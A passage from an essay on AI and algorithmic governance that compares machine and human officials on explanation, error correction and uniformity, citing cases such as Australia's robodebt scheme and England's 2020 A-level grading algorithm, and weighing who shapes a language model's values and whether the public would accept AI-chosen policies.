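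| Correcting a mistake | Often office by office | One edit changes every decision | New instructions may not be enough, and retraining may be up to the company |
| Who shaped its judgment | Teachers, colleagues, law and elected superiors | Whoever wrote the formula and chose the data | The company, its annotators and the training text |

Reasons are most useful to someone who wants to overturn a decision. A popular way to explain an algorithm's decision is to tell people what would have changed it. An immigrant might learn that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. Pamuk argues that this helps her get the permit but not judge whether the requirement is fair, and that it gives the state power over how she lives. If a child protection system told parents to move house to get their child back, they would have little choice but to try. A human caseworker could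 demand the same, but the parents could plead with her and ask how moving would help.

Pamuk would rather have governments justify the whole system by explaining how it distributes benefits and burdens and which politically chosen standards it meets. This would also serve the city's residents better, because telling a woman that the city would have spared her street if 200 fewer cars used it doesn't explain why her time counts for so little.

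Human officials can disclose just as little about their decisions. In 2025 the US State Department began using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk reports 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and says the students received no evidence or grounds for the decisions. Even with the tool, officials could still have shown a student the post that led them to revoke her visa.

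*The Root of Algocratic Illegitimacy* (2025) argues that secrecy makes a government illegitimate because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of what rulers owe the public. On this view, the usual standards apply with less force to algorithms, which do not seem to have such obligations. That may be true of algorithms, but the officials who install them still have obligations to the public. A mayor who replaced the complaints office with software, for example, would still owe residents an answer to their complaints.

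Machines have the advantage of uniformity. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 percent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the same building. A formula would give people with the same case the same result. But a uniform system also makes the same mistake everywhere. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which began sending notices to welfare recipients in 2016, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would calculate her income as $500 in every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported no income, and could send her a bill.

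An engineer could have corrected that formula in an afternoon, but the government stopped relying on averaging alone only in late 2019, and a class action ended in a settlement worth about A$1.2 billion. When an algorithm lowered about 39 percent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had recommended in 2020, the government abandoned the results within four days. How quickly a government corrects a machine seems to depend less on the software than on who is complaining and whether they can find each other. The students in England all got their grades on the same morning and had the support of parents, teachers and newspapers, while the welfare recipients got separate letters and many probably assumed the mistake was their own.

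The largest difference between a language model and an official may be who shaped their judgment. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when a model's written principles conflict or leave something open, the annotators who compare its answers and the algorithms that train it have a lot of discretion to settle the matter. OpenAI says that dozens of its people have written parts of the Model Spec, and that staff from across the company approve the final text. Civil servants bring their own opinions to work too, but they work under a council that a city's voters can replace, and those voters have no such power over OpenAI's staff.

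In one Anthropic project described by He and colleagues, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI system and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that nobody should train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers filtered out some of the conflicts between proposals, but others remained. Whoever filters them is in much the same position as the engineer reading the city's ballot.

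Lechterman raises a possible advantage of machines unrelated to their competence. Some philosophers value democracy because it doesn't rank some citizens above others, and a machine ruler would not live among us or demand privileges. This is a decent point against being ruled by experts, but it is weaker when a few dozen people at one company have written the values that guide the machine.

### What the public would accept

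Politicians choose both ends and means, so the IE University poll about replacing them with AI doesn't show whether people would accept a machine that chose only the means.

An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), comes somewhat closer. They asked 572 people to judge decisions made by EU politicians, by an AI system alone, or by politicians and AI together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and its results, but tended to see AI on its own as illegitimate. The experiment did not separate choosing goals from choosing policies.

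Researchers could test this directly by giving each person one of four short descriptions of a city's road policy, in which either voters or an AI system choose the goal and either the council or an AI system chooses the plan. If most people agree with the ends–means reply, support should drop sharply when the AI system chooses the goal and hardly at all when it chooses only the plan. Researchers could then tell a random half of each group that three different plans fit the goal, and show them how each would affect poorer commuters. If support for letting the AI system choose the plan fell much further in that half than in the other, people had probably accepted its choice because they assumed the vote had left nothing important to decide.
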